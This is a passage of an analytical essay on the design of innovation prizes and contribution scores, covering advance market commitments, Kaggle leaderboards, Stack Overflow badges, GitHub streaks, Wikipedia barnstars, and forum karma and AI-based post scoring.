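These numbers may not be reliable, because Rethink Priorities did not check them and suspected that they were calculated in different ways. One of its sources puts spending on the Ansari prize at 40 times the purse, four times the usual figure for that contest. Researchers may also be less likely to study prizes that attracted little interest.

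At least one of the figures is a mistake. Rethink Priorities says that the farm-machinery prizes cost inventors three times the reward to compete for. What Brunt and colleagues actually compared was the reward with the sale price of a single machine, and the reward was about a third of it. Developing the machine may have cost much more than that. (The manufacturers certainly grumbled in 1848 that even a winner didn't get his expenses back.)

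The ratios also tend to leave out the sponsor's spending beyond the prize itself. DARPA estimated that its driverless-vehicle contest cost $22 million, including the $2 million reward, according to the article *Eyes on the Prize*. If entrants to such a contest spend $20 million, that is ten dollars for each dollar of the reward, but only about 90 cents for each dollar of public money spent on the contest.

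A sponsor who only wants a spacecraft gains from whatever other people spend on building one, but society gives up what the engineers and materials could otherwise have produced. Whether society benefits overall depends on what the money produced and what it would otherwise have funded. Kalil, who wrote about how the US government could use prizes, suggested that some of it might otherwise go on sponsoring yacht races, in which case the public gives up little. If a team instead takes its engineers off a promising medical device, the public may give up a lot. Some teams would have built a spacecraft anyway, so their spending can't be credited to the contest.

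The historian Zorina Khan argues that the sponsor gets a free ride on the efforts of everyone who competes, and that the losers' wasted investment makes prizes a poor tool for governments. Murray and colleagues (2012), who studied an X Prize for efficient cars, reply that teams may be spending rationally on publicity, credibility and access to test facilities, which they can get without winning. Both points seem fair. Publicity can benefit a team without benefiting society, since much of it just moves attention from one company to another. But skills and working prototypes can still be useful after the contest ends.

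The Google Lunar X Prize drew enthusiasm but closed in 2018 with no winner. It offered up to $30 million in total for putting a privately funded craft on the Moon and completing set tasks there.

Kay (2011) followed the contest in its early years through site visits, interviews and questionnaires. Rethink Priorities reports that he found it attracted people and organisations outside the space industry, and that most cared more about visibility and future markets than about the money. But teams also had to raise funds, which could take them away from engineering. He concluded that a prize can make a breakthrough possible but can't bring one about by itself, and that teams may also need seed money or a promise that someone will buy what they build.

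Murray and colleagues argue that a contest can succeed without a winner if it educates the public or shows that an approach is workable. That is reasonable if the sponsor names those aims beforehand. Otherwise any contest can count as a success, because the sponsor can credit the prize if somebody wins and claim it raised awareness if nobody does. A case study without a comparison group isn't enough to distinguish a contest that worked from one that didn't.

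### Medals and cash

Entrants probably spend some of their money to gain a reputation. Reputation seems to have mattered in the farm-machinery contests, where medals were associated with larger increases in patents than cash prizes were. A medal from the Royal Agricultural Society was a powerful advertisement because farmers could not easily judge a new reaper, and the medal showed that independent engineers had tried it in a field.

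Other evidence is mixed on whether prize money helps. Among the scientific prizes that Jin and colleagues studied, those with money attached were associated with only 1.9% more growth in citations, and the money made no clear difference to the citation impact of a topic's leading scientists. Topics grew faster when the prize honoured recent work. Rethink Priorities reviewed six studies comparing money with other rewards. Some found that cash increased innovation, while others found that medals worked better. It concluded that sponsors should concentrate on prestige and use money mainly to make a prize more visible. However, a consultancy's analysis of how often prizes appeared in online searches found only a weak link between the size of the reward and the attention the prize received, so money is also limited as a way to increase visibility.

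I would be more cautious about the comparison than that advice suggests.

Adding one gold medal is not equivalent to doubling a small cash prize. The farm society's rewards were worth about a third of the price of one machine, so its records can't be used to predict what a $10 million prize would do. A new sponsor's medal would also lack the reputation of a respected society. Jim English, whom the consultancy McKinsey interviewed about running prizes, said that a $50,000 award might cost $500,000 or more a year, including publicity and administration. A medal is also worth most to a winner with something to sell, and many researchers, including those working on AI safety, have nothing to sell.

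### Khan's historical critique

Khan examined the records of prize-giving bodies in Britain, France and the United States, and came to see them as a "cautionary tale". In her account, which Rethink Priorities set out at length, most of the 18th- and 19th-century organisations that specialised in prizes for industrial inventions eventually lost faith in prizes. They never paid most of the rewards they offered. Judges often worked in private and decided inconsistently, so the inventor of the best machine could not count on winning.

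Khan also found that inventors with valuable ideas could earn more by patenting and selling them, while people with what she calls "rubbish inventions" went for the prizes. Today an inventor can usually get both a patent and a prize, but Khan objects to that too, because the prize may reward something the market would have paid for anyway. She would rather governments fix the market. On climate change, for example, she prefers a price on carbon to the $100 million X Prize for removing it from the air.

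This account only partly fits the farm competitions. They did become too expensive, and the society cut them back, but the prizes didn't obviously attract the worst inventions. The machines in Brunt and colleagues' data include 63% of the important agricultural inventions on an independent historian's list, and winning machines were somewhat more likely to have patents than losing ones (22% against 17%). The society tested entries in the field and published detailed reports, which may be why it avoided some of the failures that Khan describes.

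Khan's argument is strongest where customers already want the invention and can pay for it. It is weaker where they can't pay, and she makes an exception for tropical medicines and vaccines.

### Advance market commitments

Funders have tried the advance market commitment, the main alternative to a lump-sum prize, with vaccines for poor countries. Donors top up the payment for each dose that countries buy, and in return the manufacturer keeps the price low. A company earns nothing from a vaccine that no country wants, so the donors don't have to describe every quality of a good one in advance.

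Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the pilot in 2007 with $1.5 billion from the Gates Foundation and five governments. It targeted pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that signed a ten-year contract to supply a quarter of them, 50 million a year, would receive a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. The company would receive this money as a supplement on its early sales and could charge no more than $3.50 a dose.

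By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, with enough doses for more than 50 million children a year. By 2018, it reached nearly half of the target children in Gavi countries, a slightly higher share than in the rest of the world. By one estimate, the vaccination programme cost $83 for each year of healthy life saved.

That is good evidence for the vaccine, but it doesn't show how much the commitment contributed, because Gavi might have bought the doses under ordinary contracts. Kremer and colleagues (2020) made a rough comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. They argue that the pneumococcal vaccine is so cost-effective that the commitment was worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up delivery. However, the comparison covers only two vaccines, and Kremer had himself proposed the idea of such commitments. Critics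 point to another estimate, $4,722 for each child saved, and say that other vaccination programmes would have done more with the money.

The pilot also did not test the hardest part of the idea, which is getting companies to invent something. A pneumococcal vaccine already existed in 2007, so the commitment paid companies to build factories and supply doses, which is much less risky. Frontier, a fund launched in 2022 with $925 million for removing carbon from the air, also tries to use the mechanism. But it combines payment for results with other kinds of support, so even if it succeeds, it will be hard to tell how much the promise to buy contributed.

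## What live leaderboards do to effort

The basic contest model assumes that contestants can't see each other's progress, but many online contests last for weeks and publish the standings throughout. On Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from a set of data, a public leaderboard shows every team's score as it comes in, so contestants can check where they stand before deciding whether to keep working.

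Seeing the standings can raise or lower effort. Someone just behind the leader, who might otherwise have thought his entry good enough and stopped, learns that a little more work could win. Someone far behind learns that further work would probably be wasted, and may give up. Economists call this the discouragement effect. A leader who sees that nobody is close may also relax.

### Both effects in one game

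Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2022), in *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition*, studied a simple game in which two players compete for $10 over ten rounds. In each round, either player can pay $1 to draw a random score, and only a player's best score counts. The average draw is 8, but only 14% of draws beat 16 and 8% beat 20. In one version, players see only their own scores. In the other, they also see the best score so far and who holds it.

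When rivals' scores are hidden, a player does best to keep drawing until his own score passes about 12.2. When the standings are public, his best choice depends on whether he is ahead. In the last round, a player who is behind should pay for another draw if the top score is below 18.4, because he then has more than a 10% chance of winning a prize worth ten times the cost of the draw. The leader should draw only if his score is below 6.4, because he will often win without another draw, and a higher score helps him only if his rival would otherwise have overtaken him.

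The table applies these rules to three players who have reached the last round.

| Own best score | Rival's best score | Standings hidden | Standings shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16 | Stops, because 14 is above 12.2 | Draws, with a 14% chance of taking the lead |
| 3 | 20 | Draws | Stops, because he has only an 8% chance of taking the lead |
| 8 | 3 | Draws, because 8 is below 12.2 | Stops, because he is far enough ahead |

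The leaderboard adds a draw in the first case and removes one in each of the others. Its effect on total effort depends on how often each case occurs, which theory alone can't settle for contests in general.

### Evidence from Kaggle

Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, examined 57 Kaggle contests. The average contest had 894 teams competing for about $30,000 over 82 days. They found some evidence of discouragement. A team's latest submission was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be its last for each standard deviation the team trailed the top score. Submissions also fell by about 2% right after someone noticeably raised the top score.

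Teams that finished in the top ten did the opposite and sent about 5% more submissions after such a jump. This looks like the encouragement that theory predicts for close rivals, but some of these teams may have finished in the top ten because they responded to the setback by working harder.

All 57 contests had a leaderboard, so Lemus and Marshall couldn't compare them with contests that had none. Instead, they built a model of how a contestant decides whether to continue. After each submission, a player sees its score and learns how much effort the next one would take. He weighs that effort against how much another submission would improve his chance of winning, allowing for what his rivals may do in the time left, and either continues or quits for good. Using only teams with scores in the top quarter, they estimated the amounts of effort per submission that best explained when real teams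 quit. They then solved the model again with each player seeing only his own scores.

In these simulations, a leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21% on average and the top score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from the stronger players. Weaker players seemed to quit sooner, though that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. A sponsor who will use only the best entry loses little when weaker players leave early. Although the top score rose on average, the leaderboard lowered it in about a fifth of the contests.

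The leaderboard increased submissions more in contests where each attempt took a lot of effort relative to the prize. If attempts took no effort, everyone would keep submitting whatever the standings showed. When they take a lot, a player who can't see his rivals' scores risks working on attempts he doesn't need, so he tends to stop too early. The gain was also larger where strong players' scores varied widely from one attempt to the next. The lead then changes often, and a player who is behind has a fair chance of catching up. Lemus and Marshall suggest that leaderboards suit problems with many possible approaches, which tend to produce such varied scores.

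These results depend on the model's assumptions, such as that the same teams enter whether or not there is a leaderboard and that nobody improves with practice. To get evidence that didn't depend on the model, the researchers also ran a randomised trial. They divided 220 University of Illinois students into 44 contests of five people, half with a leaderboard and half without. Each contest lasted ten days and offered a $50 gift card for the best predictions of a restaurant's revenue from its distance to the highway.

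Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with 8 for contests without one. Their best scores were also better, by about 30% of the average best score. Roughly the same number of students took part in each, so the difference came mostly from how long they kept trying.

These gaps are far larger than those in the simulations, probably because students in the contests without a leaderboard got no feedback, not even their own scores. Someone who can't tell whether a second attempt was better than the first has little reason to make a third. The trial is good evidence that feedback of some kind increases effort, but it can't show how much of the increase came from seeing rivals' scores.

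### Evidence from the laboratory

The experiment by Hudja and colleagues separates the effect of seeing the standings from that of seeing one's own score, because players in both versions of the game saw their own scores. In the experiment, 96 Purdue University students played the two-person game, each taking part in eight contests of either kind. Pairs made an average of 8.50 draws per contest when the standings were hidden and 7.54 when they were public. The winning score was also lower with a leaderboard.

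In a second experiment, 172 other students competed in groups of four for a $30 prize. The average number of draws was 18.83 with hidden standings and 14.93 with public ones, a wider gap than in the first experiment.

The leaderboard reduced effort mainly because leaders drew less. In the last round of the two-person game, when the top score was above 15, leaders paid for another draw only 6% of the time, while followers did so 39% of the time. Followers were less easily discouraged than the theory predicted, which helps explain why the leaderboard reduced effort by less than the predicted two draws. In the four-person game, followers were more likely to keep drawing if they had shown in a separate task that they would keep putting money into a losing investment.

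Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025), in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, reached a third conclusion, that the choice of feedback makes no difference to total effort. Their game is a two-stage all-pay auction between two players, in which the loser also pays. Money bid early and late counts equally, so the only reason to bid early is to influence the rival.

Suppose the prize is $100. If neither player bids in the first stage, each then bids a random amount between zero and $100, for an average of $50 each and $100 in total. If one player instead opens with a visible bid of $30, then in equilibrium each has a 30% chance of bidding nothing more, and otherwise raises his total to a random amount between $30 and $100. The leader now spends $54.50 on average and the follower $45.50, so the total is still $100. The head start discourages the follower, but the leader's extra spending exactly offsets this.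 Goel and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide range of feedback rules, including no feedback at all.

They then compared four rules in the laboratory. One revealed the rival's exact first bid, another revealed only who was ahead, and two showed whether the bid had passed a certain level. People overbid by similar amounts under all four, and total bids did not differ significantly. This is weaker support for the theorem than it may seem, because failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. All four rules also gave players some information about their rival, so the experiment didn't compare a leaderboard with no information at all.

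### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long the contests last. With only a few rounds left, a contestant who is behind has little time to catch up, so even a moderately good top score is enough to discourage him. Hudja and colleagues chose ten rounds, the prize and the cost of a draw because their theory predicted that a leaderboard would reduce effort under those conditions. The same theory predicts that a leaderboard increases effort in a long enough contest. Their experiment therefore shows that a leaderboard can reduce effort, but it wasn't designed to test whether it usually does. On Kaggle, by comparison, the stronger teams made 40 submissions each on average, and new teams kept joining until the end.

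The number of contestants probably matters too. A leader who relaxes takes away a large part of the total effort in a two-person game, but only a small part on Kaggle, where he is one of several hundred. Kaggle teams also differ in ability, and the standings can help weak teams see that they should leave and strong ones that they should stay. In the Purdue experiments, everyone drew from the same range of scores, so a player who gave up would have been as likely as anyone else to produce the next high score.

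Goel and colleagues' game has no luck and two equally able players who can anticipate each other's plans, conditions that few research contests meet. Under these conditions, the players' combined effort uses up the full value of the prize whatever they learn during the contest, so feedback can change only who puts in effort and when.

Contestants can also learn about the problem itself from the standings. Deck and Kimbrough (2017), whose experiment Hudja and colleagues review, studied contests in which nobody knew whether a solution existed. Players who could see that their rivals had found nothing had more reason to suspect that no solution existed, and hiding the results led to more innovation. A sponsor whose problem may be unsolvable therefore has reason to consider hiding them.

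The evidence weakly favours a leaderboard for long contests with many entrants and unpredictable results. It comes from simulations of the effect of seeing rivals' scores, and from a student trial that did not separate this effect from that of seeing one's own score. The only experiments covered here that isolate the effect of seeing rivals' scores favoured hiding them, in short games between two or four people. If a few well-matched teams have a handful of attempts each, the sponsor would probably do better to tell each team its own score in private.

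### Paying before the end

A sponsor can also keep the standings public but change how they are rewarded. Most contests pay only for the final ranking, which gives people two reasons to hold back. Early on, a leader must expect someone to overtake him before the prize is paid. Later, the top score may be so high that few can hope to beat it.

A contingent prize pays out during the contest, either to whoever leads on a set date or to the first person to reach a milestone. The X Prize for carbon removal, for instance, set aside up to $15 million of its $100 million for teams that had made good progress after one year. Someone who wins money at the halfway point keeps it even if a rival overtakes him later, so early work pays better. But early work also raises the top score sooner, and paying for it leaves less money for the final prize.

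In *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, Lemus and Marshall (2023) simulated several designs for the same 57 Kaggle contests, this time using the ten best teams in each. The table shows how the number of submissions changed compared with a single prize at the end, with the same total purse.

| Design | Adjusted to suit each contest | Same rule for every contest |
|---|---|---|
| Six prizes at equal intervals | +30.5% | +30.4% |
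| One prize for reaching a milestone | +30.8% | −84.5% |
| A milestone prize and a final prize | +36.5% | +8.5% |

Milestones work well only if the sponsor knows roughly what score is achievable. If the milestone is too easy, somebody soon wins the whole prize and the others have nothing left to compete for. If it is too hard, nobody has a reason to start. Prizes tied to dates are much safer when the sponsor has to guess. The improvements in the best score were all small, at most about a twentieth of a standard deviation, but the researchers estimate that sponsors could have matched their actual results with about half the prize money.

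They also ran a trial with 405 students in 81 groups. The students in each group competed for $100 over 11 days, and every group had a leaderboard. In a third of the groups, the full amount went to the final leader. In another third, $30 went to the leader after day nine, and in the rest, $30 went to the first person to reach a milestone. In both cases, the remaining $70 was awarded at the end.

With the milestone prize, the winning entry's prediction error was lower by 0.054, about a third of the average winning error. The prize on day nine made no significant difference to the winning entry. Neither design clearly changed the total number of submissions, but both shifted work towards earlier days.

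This result doesn't fit the model very well, since in the model contingent prizes improve the best score by getting people to make more attempts. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest increase. Or the milestone may have helped by showing students how accurate a prediction could be. If so, a sponsor might get some of the benefit by publishing a target without offering money for reaching it. The researchers could set a sensible milestone because other students had already solved the same problem in their earlier trial, but a sponsor with a new problem has no earlier results to go by.

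Other evidence points against interim prizes. In a laboratory experiment by Klein and Schmutzler (2021), which Lemus and Marshall cite, a single prize at the end of a two-stage contest produced 41% more effort. For now, contingent prizes look worth trying in long contests where effort is slow to start, but a sponsor shouldn't count on saving half the prize money.

### Scoring windows

Many leaderboards have no deadline and no prize, and their organisers have to choose the period over which points count. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014) tested this choice in *Quizz*, a system that used online advertisements to find volunteers to answer quiz questions. A leaderboard of all-time scores lowered participation, while one that covered only the last week raised it.

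The discouragement effect is a likely explanation. Suppose a regular user has earned 50 points a week for 40 weeks, and a newcomer starts earning 60. If both keep up their pace, she will need 200 weeks to catch up on an all-time board, but she will be ahead on a weekly board after one week. A short scoring period gives everyone a fresh start, but it also erases the record of who has contributed most over the years, which some people may have been working to build.

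In *Health Wearables, Gamification, and Healthful Activity*, Hydari, Adjerid and Striegel studied Fitbit wearers, some of whom took part in leaderboards. Joining a leaderboard was associated with about 370 more steps a day on average. People who had been sedentary gained most, walking about 1,300 more steps a day, while those who had already been very active walked about 630 fewer.

This is the reverse of the pattern in TopCoder's programming contests, where the most skilled competitors responded best to extra rivals. The active walkers did worse on small leaderboards and gained only when they ranked highly on large ones. Some of them may have seen that their friends walked much less and eased off, like the leaders in the Purdue experiments. People chose whether to join, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide. If the pattern is real, it suits a health campaign very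 well, since the goal is to get inactive people moving, but it would suit a research contest badly.

### Public scores and hidden scores

The feedback that makes a leaderboard useful also lets people raise their scores without improving their work. Suppose contestants must predict yes or no for 100 cases, and the site scores every attempt. Someone could start by answering yes to everything, then change one answer at a time and keep each change that raised the score. After testing 100 changes, they would have a perfect score without having learned how to predict a new case.

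The same thing can happen by accident. If a team tries hundreds of methods and keeps the highest-scoring one, it will tend to pick a method that happened to suit those particular cases, which statisticians call overfitting. In the contests that Lemus and Marshall studied, one team made 665 submissions.

Kaggle deals with this by splitting the test cases into two groups. Contestants submit predictions for all of them, but the leaderboard shows only the score on the first group. The score on the second group stays hidden until the contest closes, and it alone decides the winner. In a $500,000 contest on health data, for example, 30% of the cases counted towards the public score and 70% towards the hidden one. Contestants know the percentages but not which cases belong to which group.

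Changing one answer at a time then fails. A new answer to a hidden case doesn't change the public score, so the contestant learns nothing about which answer is right. He can still reach the top of the public leaderboard, but his final score will be no better than his original guesses would have received.

Across all submissions in the 57 contests, public and hidden scores had a correlation of 0.99, yet the team leading the final public leaderboard won in only 29 contests. Both can be true because the correlation covers teams of all abilities, while tiny differences separate the teams at the top. Three winners had been 11th on the public leaderboard, and one had been 54th. This uncertainty may reduce discouragement, since a team slightly behind in public could already be ahead on the hidden cases.

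The split between public and hidden cases protects only against fitting an entry to the public ones. If the cases as a whole are a poor sample of what the sponsor cares about, the hidden score has the same fault as the public one. The protection also weakens each time the organiser reuses the hidden cases and announces the results, because contestants learn a little more about how to fit their entries to those cases. This matters most for leaderboards that never close, such as those that rank AI models, where overfitting is a known problem. One proposed remedy, the Ladder algorithm, updates a contestant's published score only when a new entry beats the previous best by a clear margin.

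## Points, badges and karma: scoring people's contributions

A Kaggle leaderboard ranks the entries in one contest and stops changing when the contest closes. Many online communities instead keep a standing score for each member that carries over from one task to the next. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, gives badges for contributions such as casting 300 votes. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, users earn karma when others vote for their posts.

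A standing score often has no money attached. It has no end date, so members can always earn another point. It also has no fixed task, so they may choose whatever way of earning points is easiest. If a site gives one point for every edit, an hour spent on 30 spelling corrections earns 30 points, while an hour spent rewriting a confused article earns one.

Points and badges can still lead to money indirectly. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, note that a hiring manager may look at a programmer's profile on GitHub, a site where people write software together, before looking at their degrees or past jobs. Eye-tracking experiments they cite found that visitors to such a profile spend time looking at its counters and badges.

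A badge differs from a place on a leaderboard because everyone can earn it. Members have no rivals to discourage them, so their effort depends on how far they are from the next badge.

### Badges on Stack Overflow

Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, built a model of how that distance affects people. Each user has a preferred mix of activities, such as 5% voting, 15% answering questions and 80% life away from the site. He can choose a different mix before each action, at a cost that rises with the square of its distance from the one he prefers. After each action there is also a small fixed chance that he leaves for good. He chooses the mix that maximises:

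*value of badges held + θ × expected value of his position after the next action − cost of departing from his preferred mix*

*θ* is the chance that he stays for another action. If it is 0.99, he has a 37% chance of staying for 100 actions, so a badge that far away gives him little reason to change his habits. If the badge is ten actions away, his chance of staying long enough is 90%. The model therefore predicts that he will shift towards the rewarded activity most strongly just before he earns the badge, and then go straight back to his preferred mix.

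Anderson and colleagues compared these predictions with Stack Overflow's records from July 2008 to the end of 2010. They looked at one badge for 300 votes of any kind and another for 600 votes on questions. Users could see how many more votes they needed. Their daily voting rose substantially before they earned a badge, then almost immediately fell back to near its earlier level. They kept asking and answering questions at about the same rate, so most of the extra voting added to their usual activity. But before earning the badge for votes on questions, they cast fewer votes on answers.

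The sample included only users who were active for at least 60 days before and after earning the badge. It leaves out anyone who earned the badge and soon left, so the real fall may have been larger.

The rise in voting before users earned the badge could be partly an illusion. Suppose a user casts ten votes a day in busy months and none in quiet ones, and has never heard of the badge. His 300th vote, which earns it, has to fall in a busy month. If researchers line up many such users by the day they earned the badge, the average will show a hump around that day. But that hump should be roughly symmetrical, so it doesn't explain why voting dropped so abruptly afterwards.

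Later work suggests that badges do steer people, but less widely than researchers had thought. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) reached this conclusion in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* by applying a new model to thousands of Stack Overflow users. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) also found that the effect depends on the type of user. A site's average may therefore combine people who chase badges and people who ignore them.

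Anderson and colleagues found that Stack Overflow users voted significantly more positively on questions before earning the 600-vote badge than afterward. The site relies on votes to show readers which contributions are good. If people approve of questions more freely to reach 600 votes, the site collects more votes, but each is a less reliable sign of quality.

The model can also be used to decide how hard a badge should be to earn. An easy badge stops motivating people once they have it, while a very hard one seems out of reach. In one simulation, a user who would otherwise take the rewarded action only five times during his whole time on the site responded most to a badge that required 75. Two badges worked better when they were spaced roughly evenly and worth about the same. Anderson and colleagues didn't test these results by changing a badge's threshold on a real site.

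### Streaks on GitHub

GitHub profiles used to show each user's current and longest streaks of consecutive days with a contribution. On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning. Moldon and colleagues used the change as a natural experiment, with data on 433,138 developers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Streaks of at least 14 days that went on past 100 | 4.4% | 2.0% |
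| Days with only one contribution, within streaks of 60 days or more | 36% | 32% |
| Share of contributions made at weekends, all developers | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| The same share, developers with a streak of 20 days or more | 24.3% | 24.0% |

The first row compares streaks that began in early 2016 with those that began in early 2017, and the others compare the year before the change with the year after. Long streaks became much rarer. One small change to a program kept a streak alive as well as a full day's work did. Before the counters were removed, more than 40% of the days in the last tenth of a long streak had only a single contribution, which suggests that some people were logging in mainly to keep their streak going.

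The weekend effect is much weaker. Over a year, the weekend share fell by only about a tenth of a percentage point, although Moldon and colleagues conclude that the counters pushed people to work on days when they would have rested. Their estimates for the weeks just before and after the change vary from 2 to 10 points depending on how many weeks they include. That range is too wide to be much use.

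They also looked for signs that developers imitated each other's streaks. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had kept up a streak of at least eight days had a mutual contact who had done the same. A year later, only 26.5% did. Some of this fall occurred because streaks were rarer. A measure that corrects for this hardly changed for eight-day streaks, although it fell for longer ones.

More than 1,600 of the developers had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many abandoned their streaks soon after the counters disappeared. Others carried on and stopped almost exactly at 100, so a target they had chosen themselves was apparently enough to keep them going without a counter.

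Moldon and colleagues think that contributions made to save a streak were unlikely to be useful, but they didn't measure quality, and a single contribution could be an important fix. The study is good evidence that the streak counter changed when people worked, but weaker evidence that it made their work worse.

### Awards on Wikipedia

The best evidence that recognition can increase effort comes from a randomised experiment on Wikipedia. Editors there can thank one another with a "barnstar", an award posted on the recipient's user page. It is free to give and brings no money. For *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), Restivo and van de Rijt randomly sampled 200 editors who were among the most productive 1% and had never received a barnstar. They gave barnstars to 100 of them, chosen at random, and followed all 200 for 90 days.

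The researchers report that a barnstar raised median productivity by 60%. They compared each editor's later edits with those from the 30 days before the experiment. The median ratios they give, 2.94 for recipients and 2.21 for the others, imply a gain of only 33%. The gain is 60% if both ratios also count the edits from those 30 days, since subtracting them would leave 1.94 and 1.21. Either gain is large for a free award. Recipients were also less likely to stop editing, since only five of the 19 editors who made no further edits had received a barnstar.

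Other users then gave further barnstars to 12 of the recipients, compared with two people in the control group. Those 12 had been no more productive than the other recipients. Receiving one award seems to have made people more likely to receive another, which is a problem for anyone who uses award counts to find the best contributors, since the first award in this experiment was given at random.

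The study measured the number of edits, not their quality. Everyone in it was already among the most active editors, so it can't show whether a barnstar would keep a newcomer editing.

### Rewards and existing motives

The barnstars came as a surprise, whereas Stack Overflow tells users in advance how to earn a badge. That difference can matter a lot in experiments on motivation. Lepper, Greene and Nisbett (1973) studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate without warning, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, with no reward on offer, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with 17 to 18% for the other two groups.

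The usual explanation is that a child who draws for a certificate starts to see drawing as a way to earn certificates. Economists say the reward has crowded out the original motive.

Psychologists have argued for decades about how often rewards reduce people's interest in a task. Cameron and Pierce (1994) combined the results of about a hundred experiments and found little harm from rewards overall. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 and found that people who expected a tangible reward were less inclined to continue once it stopped, while praise tended to have the opposite effect. Psychologists disagree partly over which experiments to include. A reward can't destroy interest in a task that was already dull, so adding dull tasks to the average hides any harm done to enjoyable ones. Most of these experiments involved short tasks and measured what people did after the reward had ended,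 so a site that never withdraws its points may not face the same problem.

An audience can also change how well payment works. Moldon and colleagues cite an experiment by Ariely, Bracha and Meier (2009), in which people pressed keys to earn donations for charity. Also paying the participants themselves increased their effort in private but did little when others would learn how they had done. Ariely and colleagues argue that people do good partly to appear generous, and that payment makes their generosity harder to see. Badges and karma are public but usually unpaid, so the result applies to them only loosely.

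The field studies show little sign of lasting damage. Stack Overflow users returned to about their old level of voting, though the study left out those who quit. The Wikipedia editors were still more active after 90 days. On GitHub, Moldon and colleagues observed only the removal of the streak counters, so nobody can tell whether developers who gave up their streaks ended up coding less than they would have if the counters had never existed. A community that depends on volunteers has some reason to choose unexpected thanks over promised rewards, but the experiments don't justify a general rule against points.

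### Karma and impact

Effective altruists usually want to affect the world beyond the forum. A forecaster at Sentinel, a team that publishes a weekly brief on global risks, listed eleven reasons why votes on the forum track impact poorly. Introductory posts get more votes than technical ones, and so do posts by well-known authors or on subjects everyone has an opinion about. The hour of publication also affects the number of votes. Some valuable projects never produce a post. Vote totals also rise as the forum grows, so 50 votes in one year might be equivalent to 100 two years later.

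Adding up votes may also undervalue the best posts. The forecaster suspects that votes rise more slowly than value, perhaps as its square root. If it is the square root, a post with 100 votes is worth 25 times as much as a post with 20. Someone who writes one post with 100 votes would then have contributed five times as much as someone who writes five posts with 20 votes each, even though their totals are the same.

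One person replied that many of these factors raise impact as well as votes. An accessible post reaches more people and so can do more good. On this view, accessibility distorts karma only to the extent that it raises votes more than impact. They thought the correlation between karma and impact was somewhere between weak and strong. Another person asked whether the complaint was about a project's direct impact or the post's own effect on the community, since voters may only be trying to judge the post's effect.

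Nobody in the exchange had data on impact, so it couldn't settle how good a measure karma is. Karma may be a fair guide to which posts other members found worth reading, but it is a poor basis for deciding whose project to fund. It can also miss most of a post's readers. The same forecaster reported that one of his posts had 169 views on the forum and about 51,000 on three other sites.

Other people have tried to build scores from the forum's contents. Brooks published scores for each author using PageRank, a method devised for web pages that gives more weight to a link if it comes from a well-linked page. He said he had begun without a clear idea of what he wanted to find.

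### An AI model's estimate of impact

In early 2026 a forum user published a script that tries to score impact directly. It covered posts from 13 January to 11 February. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, identified the main claim or proposal in each post. It then estimated how much good this would do if it were correct, how likely it was to be correct or feasible, and how novel it was. The script turned these estimates into expected impact per character of text. Leaving aside an allowance for possible harm, the published scores fit this pattern:

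*score ∝ (potential impact × chance of success × novelty) ÷ length*

The developer thought that votes and other recommendation systems undervalue ideas that will probably fail but could matter enormously. Dividing by length also makes sense for a reader with limited time. If one post is four times as long as others with the same expected impact, the reader could read four of the shorter ones instead.

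The formula is much less suitable as a target for writers. Suppose a post has 10,000 characters and the model gives its claim a 4% chance of being right. Adding another 10,000 characters of evidence raises the chance to 6%. The post is now more convincing, but its score has fallen by a quarter, because the length doubled while the chance rose by only half. The author could raise the score by cutting evidence, as long as the model's estimate fell by a smaller proportion than the length.

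A guess about the stakes can also outweigh every other factor in a score. The script ranked posts separately for five groups of beings, including humans, animals and future beings. The top post for future beings argued that digital minds will account for nearly all future welfare. The model estimated its potential impact at 10⁵⁰ and its plausibility at about 4%, and the post scored 1.34 × 10⁴². The second-place post, an interview about preventing the creation of mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms that could evade immune systems), scored 2.19 × 10⁷. The first post would still have ranked first if the model had divided its plausibility by 10³⁴. Neither people nor models can estimate potential impact well enough to justify gaps of that size.

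The interview scored only 175 in the ranking for humans. Its text, feasibility and novelty were the same as in the ranking for future beings, but the model estimated its potential impact at 8 billion for humans and 10¹⁵ for future beings.

Another problem is that the formula values the idea a post mentions rather than the difference the post makes. A notice inviting mathematicians to apply for a research mentorship came fourth in the ranking for future beings. The model assigned it a small chance of solving AI alignment (getting advanced AI systems to act as people intend). The mentorship programme may have that chance, but one more reader of the notice adds only a tiny part of it.

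The developer disagrees with some of the scores and advises people not to rely on them alone. He also warns that AI models may be biased towards the companies that made them. One advantage is that the code is public, so an author can see which estimate lowered his post's score. But he can also rewrite the post until the model scores it highly, much as a Kaggle contestant can fit his entry to the public cases. The posts were only weeks old, so nobody could yet compare the scores with what the posts achieved.

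*ea forum cards* also uses an AI model to rate posts, scoring them from 1 to 10 on qualities such as rigour, originality and clarity. The fixed scale prevents one wild guess from outweighing all the other ratings. But the model rates the writing rather than the importance of the subject, so a clear and rigorous post on a trivial subject could score very well.

### Contributions that leave no record

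All of these scores depend on what people publish. Some effective altruists argue that impact counts even when nobody can document it. Someone might help a depressed friend, who recovers, finds a better job and gives more to charity, but a record of donations would list only the friend. Work on the distant future is especially hard to document, because the results may not appear for many lifetimes.

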